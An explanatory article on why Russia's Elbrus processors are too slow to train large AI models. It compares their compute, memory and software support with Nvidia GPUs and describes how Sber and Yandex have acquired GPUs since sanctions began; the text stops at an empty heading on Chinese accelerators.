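# Why Elbrus processors cannot power Russian AI, and what Russia uses instead

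## What is Elbrus, and what does training a large AI model require of a chip?

Elbrus is a family of general-purpose processors from MCST (Moscow Center of SPARC Technologies, МЦСТ in Russian), a Moscow company. General-purpose processors, or CPUs, run operating systems and ordinary programs. Elbrus chips are used mainly in Russian government servers, industrial controllers and military equipment. *Российская платформа Эльбрус, её возможности и экосистема решений*, a set of MCST slides by Мухин, calls Elbrus a "domestic and sovereign platform". The label is partly accurate, because MCST itself designs the processor architecture, the circuits, the compiler and an operating system. But it owns no chip factory, and in 2022 it lost its Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC.

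### MCST and its customers

MCST was founded on 2 March 1992, after the Soviet Union and its state computer enterprises had disappeared, according to WikiChip's *MCST*. Its founders came from the Lebedev Institute of Precision Mechanics and Computer Engineering, a Moscow institute that had built Soviet computers since 1948, some of them already named Elbrus. *РОССИЙСКИЙ ПРОЦЕССР «ЭЛЬБРУС»* (Горшенин, 2021), a slide presentation on the company, credits MCST with design work in 1995 on the first 64-bit UltraSPARC processor of the American firm Sun. The first Elbrus microprocessor followed in 2007 and ran at 300 MHz. MCST now employs about 450 people, 340 of them in research and development, according to *Создание решений на платформе Эльбрус и ОС Нейтрино* (Трушкин, 2025), slides by the company's deputy director for development.

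Elbrus customers are mostly state bodies. Горшенин lists a data centre that processes passport and visa documents, Interior Ministry servers for traffic offences and fingerprint analysis, a Pension Fund database, and railway computers that control track switches. Some entries on the list were more limited than they may sound. For instance, the Bank of Russia had only prototypes of a backup payment system. On the military side, Трушкин's list of Elbrus software includes BagrOS-4000, a real-time operating system from the aircraft maker Sukhoi.

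MCST aims its workstations and servers primarily at customers with high security demands, according to Moscow Export's *JSC "MCST"*, a trade catalogue entry. Elbrus hardware can tag each value in memory as an address or as ordinary data. In this protected mode, a program cannot forge an address or write past the end of a block of memory, which are two common methods of attack. Buyers who distrust foreign chips also get a processor core that uses no licensed foreign design, although the smaller Elbrus-2C3 contains graphics circuits from the British company Imagination.

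The most prominent recent use of Elbrus is in the Soyuz-5 rocket, which first flew from Baikonur on 30 April 2026. Dmitry Bakanov, the head of the space agency Roscosmos, told an industry forum that September that the rocket's control system has an eight-core Elbrus. He said that the change had required new hardware and software, and that power consumption had fallen, according to Российская газета's *Новые технологии для российского космоса* (2026). In early July 2026 the Sitronics Group also announced the first prototype of a server with two 16-core Elbrus chips, for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, according to Frontier India's *Russia Unveils Powerful New Elbrus-16S Server*.

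### How a VLIW processor works

Elbrus differs from Intel, AMD and Arm processors in how it finds operations to run in parallel. A program is a sequence of small operations, such as adding two numbers, reading a value from memory or jumping to another place in the code. The simplest processor finishes each operation before it starts the next, which wastes time because many neighbouring operations do not depend on one another and could run together.

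Most modern high-performance CPUs look for independent operations while the program runs. Their circuits examine a window of upcoming instructions, check which ones have their inputs ready, and start those first, even if they come later in the program. Elbrus leaves this job to the compiler, the program that translates source code into machine code. The compiler finds independent operations in advance and packs them into one long instruction, which is why the design is called "very long instruction word", or VLIW. The processor then executes these long instructions in the order given.

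МЦСТ's *Руководство по эффективному программированию на платформе «Эльбрус»* (2024), the company's programming manual, illustrates this with five operations:

1. a = x / 7
2. b = y + 1
3. c = b × 8 (which the chip does by shifting bits)
4. d = x × x
5. e = y × y

Only operation 3 has to wait for another one, because it needs the value of b. A compiler can therefore schedule the code like this:

| Long instruction | Operations that start together |
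|---|---|
| First | a = x / 7; b = y + 1; d = x × x; e = y × y |
| Second | c = b × 8 |

Five operations now start in two clock cycles instead of five. An Elbrus core can start more at once, because each long instruction can drive six arithmetic units and has further slots for jumps, logical conditions and reading arrays. Мухин puts the maximum at 25 operations per cycle in each core.

Whether the compiler can fill those slots depends on the program. Loops over long arrays work best. If each pass through a loop is independent of the one before, the compiler can start later passes before the first has ended. Elbrus has registers that shift with each pass to keep the values of successive passes apart. A separate unit fetches array elements from memory ahead of time if their addresses follow a regular pattern.

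Signal processing consists largely of such loops. Трушкин reproduces a 2015 Russian comparison on radar data between the Elbrus-4C, an older four-core chip, and a specialised signal processor from Texas Instruments, also a VLIW design. The Elbrus, at 0.8 GHz, took 3.62 time units to complete the main processing cycle. The Texas Instruments chip, at 1 GHz, took 4.06 with data arranged to suit its cache, and an estimated 3.23 with its dedicated data-moving hardware. The seller chose this single workload, but one would expect a VLIW chip to do well on workloads of this kind.

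Unpredictable code is harder to schedule because the direction of a branch, or the time a value takes to arrive from memory, is often known only at run time, after the schedule is fixed. VLIW processors cannot reorder instructions during execution (Левченко, 2024, *Динамический анализ качества работы оптимизации асинхронной программной подкачки данных в компиляторе LCC*). If one operation in a long instruction has to wait for its data, everything behind it waits too, whereas an out-of-order processor can often run other instructions in the meantime.

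Even a short function can leave most of an Elbrus processor idle. The manual from МЦСТ includes one with an addition, a subtraction, a division and two multiplications, most of which need the result of the step before. The compiled version spreads nine long instructions over 34 clock cycles, and only the first instruction starts two of the five calculations at once. Any processor would have to wait for those results, but an out-of-order chip can fill the wait with work from further along in the program, while Elbrus can do only the work the compiler scheduled there.

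MCST has partial remedies. Elbrus can carry out both sides of a short branch and discard the wrong one, or read data early and check afterwards that the value is still valid. Programmers can also run a program on sample data, record which parts run most often, and recompile it using that record. According to the manual, performance may drop considerably if real use differs from the sample. MCST plans to add a branch predictor, long standard in other CPUs, only in the seventh generation.

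Most commercial software is compiled for x86, the instruction set used by Intel and AMD. Elbrus can run it through a translator that converts the code on the fly. Mukhin puts the performance loss at about 20%, a company figure that presumably varies a good deal between programs.

### The product line

The table lists the four Elbrus chips relevant here. Its figures come from Трушкин, except for the 64-bit speeds of the first three chips, which come from Горшенин. Speeds are in GFLOPS, or billions of arithmetic operations per second on decimal numbers.

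| Chip | Year | Process node | Cores | Clock speed | Peak speed, 32-bit | Peak speed, 64-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elbrus-8C | 2015 | 28 nm | 8 | 1.3 GHz | 250 | 125 |
| Elbrus-8CB | 2018 | 28 nm | 8 | 1.5 GHz | 580 | 290 |
| Elbrus-16C | 2021–22 | 16 nm | 16 | 2.0 GHz | 1,500 | 768 |
| Elbrus-2C3 | 2021–22 | 16 nm | 2 | 2.0 GHz | 192 | 96 |

The process node is the generation of manufacturing technology; a smaller number means a newer process and more transistors in the same area. English-language sources often write the chip names as 8S, 8SV, 16S and 2S3, because the Cyrillic letters С and В correspond to S and V. MCST designed the 16C, its flagship, primarily for desktops and servers that must meet Russian government security and reliability requirements, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russian Company Tapes Out 16-Core Elbrus CPU*. The 2C3 is a small chip for terminals, laptops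 and embedded computers.

The peak speeds follow from the long instruction. Each 8CB core has six arithmetic units, and each unit can multiply and add four 32-bit numbers in one step, which counts as two operations per number. That makes 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 operations per core per cycle. With eight cores and 1.5 billion cycles per second, the total is 576 billion operations per second, which the slides round up to 580 billion. A program reaches this speed only if the compiler fills every arithmetic slot in every cycle and the data always arrive in time.

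Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can move data to and from its main memory, is up to 200 gigabytes per second for the 16C and 50 for the 2C3. Up to four 8C, 8CB or 16C processors can share memory in one machine. In the 8C and 8CB, each link between processors carries 12 gigabytes per second.

### What training demands

A neural network is a very large set of numbers called parameters, arranged in tables called matrices. To train a language model, a computer feeds it text in small pieces called tokens, and the model predicts each next token. The computer compares these predictions with the real tokens, calculates how each parameter contributed to the error, and adjusts all the parameters slightly. It repeats this with new text, often hundreds of thousands of times.

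Nearly all of the arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and its amount is easy to estimate. When the model makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. Tracing the error back through the network costs about twice as much again. That gives roughly six operations per parameter per token:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A model with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, trained on a trillion tokens therefore needs about 4.2 × 10²² operations. Nvidia's H100, a GPU from 2022, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. One H100 running constantly at its peak would need 16 months. A thousand would need about 12 hours at peak speed, but more than twice that in practice, because large training runs usually reach less than half of the peak. The largest models take hundreds or thousands of times as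 many operations.

A speed in FLOPS means little without the precision, which is the number of bits used for each number. Scientific computing mostly uses 64 bits, since small rounding errors can build up over a long simulation. Neural networks work with much less precise numbers, and training now relies mainly on formats of 16 bits or fewer. The most common is BF16, which covers the same range of sizes as a 32-bit number but keeps only two or three significant digits. Shorter numbers take less memory and less time to move, and the circuits that multiply them are far smaller, so a designer can fit many more on a chip. AI accelerators also have units that multiply whole blocks of a matrix in one step. A chip's 64-bit or 32-bit speed is therefore a poor guide to how fast it can train a model.

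A chip's arithmetic units sit idle if data arrives too slowly. The H100 reads about 3 terabytes per second from memory stacked beside the processor, and to keep its arithmetic units busy at that rate, it must perform around 300 operations for every byte it fetches. Large matrix multiplications allow this because each number, once fetched, is used in thousands of calculations. But the chip needs enough fast storage next to its arithmetic units to hold the blocks of the matrices it is working on.

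Memory capacity is also a constraint. In a common setup, training needs about 16 bytes per parameter: the parameter itself in 16 bits, its latest correction, and 32-bit working copies that keep small adjustments from being lost to rounding. A model with 7 billion parameters therefore needs about 112 gigabytes, plus memory for intermediate results, while a standard H100 has 80. Even this small model has to be split across several chips or have its data moved in and out of slower memory.

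Chips that train a model together have to synchronize their work. In the simplest arrangement, each chip holds a full copy of the model, processes its own share of the text, and then averages its corrections with those of the other chips. For the same model, each round of corrections takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits. A link of 10 gigabytes per second needs 1.4 seconds to send them once. An H100 can send data to other chips in the same server at up to 450 gigabytes per second, which cuts this to about 30 milliseconds. This exchange happens at every step, so with slow links expensive chips sit idle much of the time, and each additional chip helps less than the last.

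Training also requires software that works with the chip. Researchers usually write their code in a framework such as PyTorch rather than for a particular chip. One line can describe a whole layer of a network, and the framework calls ready-made routines to compute it. On Nvidia hardware these routines come from CUDA, a programming platform with its own compiler and libraries that Nvidia has developed since 2007. CUDA's libraries cover matrix multiplication, the other operations of a neural network and communication between chips. The maker of a different chip has to supply fast equivalents for all of these and connect them to the frameworks. A missing routine can stop a training run altogether, and a slow one can hold up the rest. MCST has a mathematical library, EML, with more than 4,000 functions. It includes matrix multiplication, which is only one of the routines that training requires.

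### Training and inference

Inference means running a finished model, for example to answer a question or recognise a face. It requires much less of a chip than training does. The computer makes predictions without tracing errors back, so it needs about two operations per parameter per token instead of six, and it handles far fewer tokens for one answer than in training. It also stores no corrections, so the 7-billion-parameter model that took up 112 gigabytes in training fits into 14 gigabytes, or into 7 if each parameter is rounded to 8 bits, usually with little loss of quality. Either version fits on one machine, so it needs no fast links to others.

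For a chatbot with a single user, the bottleneck is usually memory bandwidth, because the model writes one token at a time and the chip has to read essentially every parameter for each one. A computer with 100 gigabytes per second of bandwidth can read a 14-gigabyte model about seven times a second. However fast its arithmetic, it can therefore produce at most about seven tokens per second, which is slow but usable. The small networks that read number plates or inspect parts on a production line are far less demanding, and ordinary CPUs run many of them easily. Serving a large model to millions of people, like training one, requires many accelerators.

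A chip can therefore be useful for inference even if it cannot practically train models. Training and inference also differ in the software they use. Трушкин lists ONNX Runtime among the software for Elbrus, and this program is mainly used to run models that have already been trained, often on other hardware.

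## Why can Elbrus not train large neural networks?

Elbrus processors cannot train large neural networks mainly because they are too slow. At the 16-bit precision now usual in training, an Nvidia H100 does about 660 times as much arithmetic per second as the Elbrus-16C, MCST's fastest chip. MCST cannot obtain nearly enough chips to make up for their low speed. Most neural-network software for Elbrus is also meant for running small models.

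### Arithmetic and memory

| | Elbrus-16C | Nvidia H100 | H100 advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed, 32-bit (FP32) | 1.5 TFLOPS | 67 TFLOPS | 45 times |
| Peak speed, 16-bit (BF16) | no BF16 hardware, so 1.5 TFLOPS | 989 TFLOPS | 660 times |
| Memory bandwidth | 0.2 TB/s | 3.35 TB/s | 17 times |

One TFLOPS is a trillion operations per second. The H100 figures are based on Nvidia's data sheet, which lists a BF16 speed of 1,979 TFLOPS. That speed assumes that half the values in one of the matrices are zeros, arranged in a regular pattern so the chip can skip them. Ordinary training uses full matrices, for which the peak speed is half as high.

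The BF16 row matters most for training. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers makes the H100 about 15 times faster, thanks to its matrix units, but does not speed up the 16C. The 16C belongs to the sixth Elbrus generation, and Мухин lists BF16, 8-bit integers and matrix operations for AI among the improvements of the seventh. A programmer could still store numbers in 16 bits to save memory, but the 16C would have to expand them to 32 bits before multiplying.

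The gap in memory bandwidth is much smaller. The 16C also needs less bandwidth because its arithmetic units are slow. Seven or eight operations per byte read from memory are enough to keep them busy, compared with about 300 for the H100. Memory would therefore rarely be the bottleneck in training. The 16C's bandwidth would in theory allow a 14-gigabyte language model to generate up to 14 tokens per second for a single user. Memory capacity may even be a strength, since TechRadar's *This Russian CPU surpasses AMD EPYC, Intel Xeon on one critical feature* rates the 16C's memory support above that of AMD's server platforms.

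### A worked example

By the formula in the previous section, a training run of 10²⁵ operations, roughly the scale of the largest models of 2023, is enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. This example assumes 5,000 chips running at an average of 40% of their peak speed.

- Elbrus-16C: 5,000 × 1.5 × 10¹² × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. The run takes 3.3 × 10⁹ seconds, or about 106 years.
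- H100: 5,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. The run takes about 58 days.

The calculation favors Elbrus because it assumes perfect scaling, with 5,000 chips doing exactly 5,000 times the work of one. According to TechRadar, the fastest network port built into the 16C is 10-gigabit Ethernet, which carries at most 1.25 gigabytes per second. One round of corrections for this model takes up 200 gigabytes at 16 bits, so each chip would need at least 160 seconds to send it. If the model processes 4 million tokens between corrections, the arithmetic for each round takes about 800 seconds. Sending the corrections could then add a fifth to the 106 years, although faster network cards would reduce this.

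More chips would not solve the problem. Matching the 5,000 H100s would take 3.3 million Elbrus chips, each processing about one token per training round. In each round, the chips would calculate for roughly a second and then spend far longer exchanging corrections to the model.

Elbrus chips could train smaller models. On the same assumptions, 5,000 of them would take a little over five months to train the 7-billion-parameter model from the previous section on a trillion tokens, while the H100s would take about six hours. A single Elbrus server could train a small image-recognition network, if the software supports it.

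### What the software can do

*Special aspects of matrix operation implementations for low-precision neural network model* (Limonova, Neiman-zade and Arlazarov, 2020) tests whether 8-bit integers make neural networks run faster on Elbrus, as they often do on Intel and Arm processors. The researchers, including Neiman-zade of MCST, wrote their own matrix multiplication because existing 8-bit software did not suit the Elbrus design. Their method divides the matrices into blocks that fit into the chip's fast internal memory and rearranges the numbers in each block so that the processor can fetch them in order.

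They compared this code with the floating-point multiplication in MCST's EML library. They ran the tests on the old Elbrus-4C and averaged each running time over a million repetitions. The table gives four of the nine matrix sizes.

| Matrices multiplied | 8-bit integers | Floating point (EML) |
|---|---|---|
| 16×9 by 9×100 | 0.04 ms | 0.01 ms |
| 16×400 by 400×400 | 0.62 ms | 0.50 ms |
| 32×400 by 400×1600 | 4.57 ms | 3.94 ms |
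| 32×800 by 800×2500 | 14.05 ms | 11.90 ms |

The 8-bit version was slower at all nine sizes. Limonova and colleagues attribute this to the time spent rearranging the numbers. Elbrus can also perform most integer vector operations in only two of its six arithmetic channels. Floating-point operations can use four channels on the 4C and all six on the 8C and 8CB. The researchers therefore expected 8-bit code to compare even worse on the newer chips, though they did not measure this. They recommend short floating-point formats or simpler networks instead, and would use 8-bit integers mainly to save memory.

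The floating-point results are quite good for such an old chip. The largest multiplication involves 128 million operations, so EML reached about 11 billion per second. The 4C's four cores together peak at 50 billion. If the test used only one core, as seems likely, the library came close to that core's limit. MCST can evidently write fast matrix code, but the hardware's peak speed limits how fast any code can run.

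The test concerned inference with small networks, such as those that read documents and number plates. Later work at Limonova's institute also concerns this kind of inference. ФИЦ ИУ РАН (2024) lists a method that stores numbers in about 4.6 bits for inference on CPUs, as part of an effort to get the most out of Russian hardware. MCST's support for ONNX Runtime also helps mainly with running trained models.

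An Elbrus server might host GPUs and leave the training to them. The 16C has 32 lanes of PCI Express 3.0, the standard connection for graphics cards, which is enough for two cards at full width. Each would exchange data with the processor at up to 15 gigabytes per second in each direction, about a quarter of what the H100's connector allows. Drivers are a harder problem, because Nvidia publishes its CUDA software for x86 and Arm processors but not for Elbrus. MCST's translator can run entire x86 operating systems, so it might in principle run Nvidia's driver too, but there seems to be no public demonstration of this.

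Even if an Elbrus server worked with Nvidia cards, the GPUs would do nearly all of the AI arithmetic. CNews' *Россия ищет замену Nvidia* (2026) says GPUs and similar chips do 90% of AI computing, with CPUs in a supporting role. The server would still depend on foreign chips, which a current proposal would allow in state systems.

### Sberbank's trial

The best-known test of Elbrus servers had nothing to do with AI. SberInfra, the infrastructure arm of Sberbank, presented its results in December 2021. It had compared machines with two and four Elbrus-8C chips against a server with two Intel Xeon Gold 6230 processors, a 2019 model that the bank already used. Tom's Hardware's *Russian-Made Elbrus CPUs Fail Trials, 'A Completely Unacceptable Platform'* reports these results:

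| Test | Elbrus-8C compared with the Intel server |
|---|---|
| 44 functional requirements | failed 84% |
| SPEC CPU 2017, a general speed test | 2.6 to 3.2 times slower |
| PostgreSQL database, transactions per $100,000 | 1.7 to 3.3 times fewer |
| Java applications | response times 23 to 26 times longer |

Many of the functional failures concerned the server rather than the processor. The machine was hard to pull out of its rack, lacked proper indicator lights, and could not be managed remotely. The general speed test showed a gap of about three times, much smaller than the 20 to 30 times the engineers had expected.

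The Java result was by far the worst. This may be partly because Java programs are usually compiled while they run, which leaves little time for the careful scheduling that Elbrus depends on. Tuning improved the times, and Sberbank's representative, Anton Zhbankov, said that the bank was "pleasantly surprised that it works at all". Sberbank still refused to deploy the machines.

The trial provides little direct evidence about neural networks, and it used a chip with a sixth of the 16C's peak speed. But Sberbank, one of Russia's main AI developers, found Elbrus inadequate even for ordinary server work, at a time when it could still buy Intel processors freely.

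### The loss of TSMC and the restart in 2026

Two months after the trial was published, Russia invaded Ukraine, and TSMC stopped making Russian chips because of the sanctions that followed, which left MCST with no one to manufacture its designs. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), TSMC's factory in Hsinchu had produced almost all processors from MCST and Baikal Electronics, the other main Russian CPU designer.

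The shortage soon affected the state's own orders. In November 2024, the newspaper Vedomosti reported that MCST had missed deadlines for defence contracts and the Interior Ministry was having trouble replacing its servers with Elbrus machines, according to www1.ru. That autumn, MCST came under external management, with Elvis, a competing chip designer, taking over the running of the company. The Ministry of Industry and Trade imposed this because there were no new batches of processors, according to www1.ru's *"Elbrus" is back in service*.

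MCST's external management had ended by late 2025, and a sale of the company was planned. On 23 January 2026 Andrei Pimenov, previously Elvis's marketing director, became chief executive. He replaced Alexander Kim, who had led MCST since 1992.

In June 2026, CNews' *В России реанимировано производство «железа» на «Эльбрусах»* reported that MCST had resumed deliveries of the 16C and 2C3 to Russia from factories in a "friendly country". The report relies on four unnamed sources, two at electronics manufacturers and two senior managers at chip companies. According to www1.ru, they put the volumes at thousands of 16Cs and dozens of 2C3s. MCST has not commented. The country is most likely China, since few others outside the sanctions coalition can make 16 nm chips, but this is a guess.

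Thousands of chips are useful for government servers. The 16C server Sitronics announced in July is meant for virtualisation, cloud computing and data analysis, according to CNews' *Sitronics Group разработала опытные образцы высокопроизводительного сервера на базе российского процессора «Эльбрус-16С»* (2026). But thousands of chips provide very little computing power for training. At peak, 5,000 16Cs together perform 7.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, slightly less than one Nvidia server with eight H100s.

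Other state customers are waiting for these chips. One MCST project, a network of control centres for the security agencies, will need about a million Russian-made chips, according to www1.ru.

### The 32-core chip

MCST had planned a processor better suited to AI. In 2020 the Ministry of Industry and Trade offered about 7.5 billion rubles, then worth $98.7 million, to develop the Elbrus-32C by the end of 2025. *Russian Chipmaker Preps to Develop 32-Core Elbrus Processors* (Shilov, 2020) lists the requirements: a 7 nm process or better, on-chip AI accelerators, and memory bandwidth of at least 170 gigabytes per second.

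Мухин's undated slides describe a chip with at least 32 cores and up to 60 TFLOPS, but now on a process of "16 nm or finer". He does not specify the precision. Doubling the 16C's cores and slightly raising its clock speed would give only about 4 TFLOPS at 32-bit precision, so the 60 TFLOPS figure is almost certainly for BF16 or 8-bit numbers.

If the 60 TFLOPS is a BF16 figure, 5,000 such chips would finish the run in the worked example in about two years and eight months instead of 106 years, again assuming perfect scaling and 40% of peak speed. But there is no public sign that MCST finished the 32C by the deadline, or that anyone formally cancelled it. The processor line-up in Трушкин's 2025 slides does not include it.

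### Could Russian factories make these chips?

Russia's factories are well behind what even the 16C needs. Mikron, the most advanced large producer, makes chips mainly at 90 nm and coarser. A government plan drafted in 2022 aimed for 28 nm by 2030. Even if the plan succeeded, Russia could not make the 16C at home, because that chip needs a finer node than the 28 nm TSMC used for the Elbrus-8C in the 2010s.

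To build modern factories under sanctions, Russia needs its own chipmaking equipment, but the state programme to develop it has received much less money than planned. The programme received 23.7 billion rubles of a planned 43.3 billion in 2024, and 15.7 billion of a planned 40 billion in 2025, according to figures from deputy industry minister Vasily Shpak in www1.ru's *Electronic Machine Building Faces Failure* (2025). The ministry expected to be more than 60 research projects short by the end of 2025.

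Angstrem, a chipmaker in Zelenograd near Moscow that supplies the defence industry, lost 206.8 million rubles in 2025 on revenue of 4.1 billion, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s Largest Chip Maker Posts 98% Profit Collapse* (2026).

The government has also lowered its 2030 target for the share of Russian-made electronics in state projects from 80% to 58.7%, according to *russia Has Officially Admitted the Failure of Its “Electronic Sovereignty” Initiative* (2026). Its publisher, the Foreign Intelligence Service of Ukraine, has a wartime interest in making Russia look weak, but the funding figures point in the same direction.

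### Other Russian AI chips

Several Russian companies design chips specifically for neural networks. The best established is the Moscow research centre Module, whose NeuroMatrix processors have their own software for deep networks. Landyshev's *Inference parallelism of deep convolutional neural networks on the NM6408 ASIC* describes how to run image-recognition networks on one of these processors or several together. In November 2026 Module and the server maker E-Flops reported that the NMQuad accelerator works in two E-Flops servers (CNews, *«Е-Флопс» и НТЦ «Модуль» подтвердили совместимость модульных серверов М1 и М2*, 2026). The tests covered inference for computer vision, so NMQuad could be useful for cameras and industrial inspection, but they don't show that the chip can train a language model.

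A newer accelerator, LinQ HX, appeared in July 2026. CNews' *Резидент ОЭЗ «Технополис Москва» создал ускоритель для нейросетей* (2026) calls it the country's first neural-network accelerator, which seems inconsistent with Module's earlier products. It is intended for robots and smart-city systems, according to Московская правда's *Создан первый отечественный ИИ-ускоритель для роботов и умных городских систем* (2026). These are also typically inference tasks.

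CNews' *«ХайТэк» и «К2 НейроТех» договорились разрабатывать и внедрять решения для ИИ* (2026) reports that another accelerator developer, HiTech, agreed on 4 December 2026 to develop products for AI and high-performance computing with the integrator K2 NeuroTech. To replace Nvidia in training, any of these companies would need a far faster chip, fast links between thousands of these chips, software that can train models as well as run them, and a factory willing to make the chip. The lack of such a factory stopped MCST for four years.

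## Which chips do Sber and Yandex use, and how do they get them?

Sber, the technology and banking group built around Sberbank, and Yandex, Russia's largest search company, train their AI models on Nvidia GPUs. Their five publicly known supercomputers date from 2019 to 2021, when both companies could still buy these GPUs freely. Since the invasion of Ukraine, Russian buyers have had to get newer Nvidia chips through intermediaries, and neither company discloses how many it has bought.

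### The supercomputers bought before 2022

| Machine | Owner | Year | Nvidia GPU | Number of GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christofari | Sber | 2019 | V100 | about 1,200 |
| Lyapunov | Yandex | 2020 | A100 | about 1,100 |
| Christofari Neo | Sber | 2021 | A100 | about 800 |
| Galushkin | Yandex | 2021 | A100 | about 1,100 |
| Chervonenkis | Yandex | 2021 | A100 | 1,592 |

Yandex's *Supercomputers* gives the GPU count for Chervonenkis, and ServerNews' *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников* (2026) gives the years of the three Yandex machines. The other GPU counts are estimates from TOP500 entries, which count CPU cores and GPU computing units together. For example, Christofari Neo's entry lists 98,208 cores. Each server accounts for 992, with 128 from the CPUs and 108 from each of eight A100s, so the machine has 99 servers and 792 GPUs.

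The A100, released in 2020, peaks at 312 TFLOPS in BF16, about a third of the H100's speed. The V100 in the older Christofari reaches 125 TFLOPS and has no BF16 hardware, so its users have to train in an earlier 16-bit format. That format covers a much narrower range of values, which makes training less stable.

Yandex trained its large language model, YandexGPT, on A100 machines, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026). At 40% of its peak speed, Chervonenkis would take about 19 months to complete the previous section's example run of 10²⁵ operations, which the 5,000 H100s would finish in 58 days. It could train the example's smaller, 7-billion-parameter model in about two and a half days. Chervonenkis is useful for models of moderate size, but too slow for the largest ones of 2023, let alone those of 2026.

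Chervonenkis ranked 19th in the TOP500 of November 2021. By June 2026 it had dropped to 101st, with Galushkin at 134th and Lyapunov at 161st, according to ServerNews. They fell because owners elsewhere had added faster machines. The ranking may miss newer Russian systems, because entry is voluntary and a company that bought chips in spite of sanctions has good reason not to disclose them.

### What the export controls forbid

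Since 24 February 2022, the US Commerce Department has required a licence for almost any export of advanced electronics to Russia, and its stated policy is to deny most applications. The rule also covers chips made abroad with American software or equipment, including Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, which TSMC makes in Taiwan. South Korea and Japan soon imposed bans of their own.

Taiwan followed in June 2022 with technical limits so low that they cover nearly every modern processor. According to *Vital Microchip Sanctions Will Hit Russian Computing Power Hard* (Urusov, 2023), Taiwanese companies may not sell Russia chips that run faster than 25 MHz (an A100 runs at up to 1,410 MHz), have more than 144 pins, or calculate with numbers of 32 bits or more. Foreign firms that break the American rule risk secondary sanctions, which can cut them off from American technology.

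Nvidia suspended shipments to Russia in March 2022. That August, the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence to sell the A100 and the upcoming H100 to China or Russia. Nvidia said it had no customers in Russia, and in October it closed its Russian office.

When foreign suppliers left, the Russian government legalised parallel imports, the purchase of listed goods through third countries without the maker's consent. This protects Russian importers from trademark claims at home, but it does not make the sale legal in the country the chips came from.

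### Conflicting evidence on later supply

AsiaOne's *Kazakhstan boosts AI co-operation with Russia* (2026), a Reuters story from November, gives the bleakest account. It reports that sanctions have halted Russia's imports of the American chips needed for training, and that the country built its AI supercomputers before the war. The construction dates are easy to check for the five machines above because their owners announced them publicly, but the story names no source for the claim that imports have halted. Reuters can establish that Nvidia no longer sells to Russia, but a few hundred GPUs in an unannounced cluster would be much harder to detect. Reuters also notes that Russian companies keep information about their data centres confidential.

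*As DeepSeek Rises, Russia Falls Behind On AI* (Dobrynin, 2025), an article for Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty (RFE/RL), cites a different account from an unnamed AI expert with close ties to Sber's AI team. The expert said the company had accumulated around 9,000 GPUs since February 2022, a number RFE/RL could not confirm. Someone in that position could well have heard about purchases from the engineers who use the chips. But the expert did not say which models Sber had bought, which matters because "GPU" covers everything from a cheap graphics card to an H100.

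The Russian manufacturer Delta Computers has also built a server around chips that no one may legally export to Russia. The Delta Sprut XL, presented in December 2025, has Intel Xeon 6 processors and space for up to 20 Nvidia H200s, according to Sokolov in *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*. Nvidia began shipping the H200 in 2024, so any H200s now in Russia cannot have come from pre-war stock. Delta's founder, Andrey Chernyshev, admitted in May 2025 that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips". He said the company's own contribution was the server design, which fits more accelerators on one board than Western models usually do.

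Delta's data sheet is evidence that the company is prepared to build the server, but doesn't show that it has delivered one. Sokolov, a military analyst in Kyiv, concludes that Delta depends on smuggled chips. This is a reasonable inference for any server it has filled with H200s, but he identifies no shipment or buyer, and nothing connects the machine to Sber or Yandex.

Customs records are better evidence because they list actual shipments. The Insider's *Sovereign cyberpunk* uses them to trace server parts that reached Russia in 2023 and 2024. Russia imported $13 million worth of processors from Intel, AMD and Altera in 2024, mostly through companies in Hong Kong. Many servers on the government's list of domestic products run on such processors. The money would buy only about 2,500 chips at $5,300 each, the retail price of one high-end Intel server processor. Many more probably arrived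 inside complete servers, since the business newspaper RBC counted 35,000 servers delivered to Russia that year. The investigation does not cover GPUs, but it shows that banned server parts were still arriving two years after the controls began.

Russian customers also used about six times as much cloud GPU time in the first half of 2026 as a year before, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race*. A rise that large is hard to explain without new cards, though cloud companies could have achieved some of it by using their existing ones more fully. The most widely used GPU among surveyed Russian companies is Nvidia's A4000, according to the same article. The A4000 is a workstation card from 2021 with 16 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to run a small language model but far too little for serious training.

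The evidence suggests that official sales ended in 2022 and that a smaller, irregular trade continues. How much of that trade consists of H100s or better is unknown. In October 2026, the science outlet T-invariant still described Chervonenkis as the most powerful of Russia's publicly disclosed supercomputers, in an article Meduza republished as *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026). Sber or Yandex may have built a larger cluster since 2021 without disclosing it.

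### The cost of parallel imports

Russian buyers pay more for GPUs because every intermediary adds a margin and charges for the legal risk. The Russia Program's *Russia Is Drifting from U.S. to Chinese Technological Dependency* describes the resulting infrastructure as more expensive and less reliable than in countries not under sanctions, but does not quantify the difference. Reliable prices for an H100 or H200 delivered to Russia are not public.

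Getting enough chips is probably a bigger problem for training than their price. According to Dobrynin, suppliers in countries such as Kazakhstan cannot get chips quickly or in large numbers, and firms in China and India fear sanctions if they sell to Russia. A bank can add servers for a chatbot a few at a time, but a training cluster works best with thousands of identical GPUs. If the chips arrive in small lots of different models, the faster ones spend much of their time waiting for the slower ones.

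Nvidia also refuses to honour warranties on chips imported this way. GPUs fail fairly often under constant load, and one failure can interrupt a training run across the whole cluster until engineers replace the chip and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Russian operators can't send broken parts back to the supplier as Western ones do, so they have to keep spare chips they could otherwise use, or take parts from other servers.

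Urusov predicted in 2023 that parallel imports would not close the gap and that Russia's available computing power would keep shrinking. He seems to have been right about the gap, but his second prediction looks too pessimistic, at least for GPUs in the cloud. The Russia Program also goes too far in claiming that Russian companies can adapt existing models but cannot train new ones from scratch. Chervonenkis is fast enough to train a modest model from scratch if it keeps running.

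### Chinese accelerators

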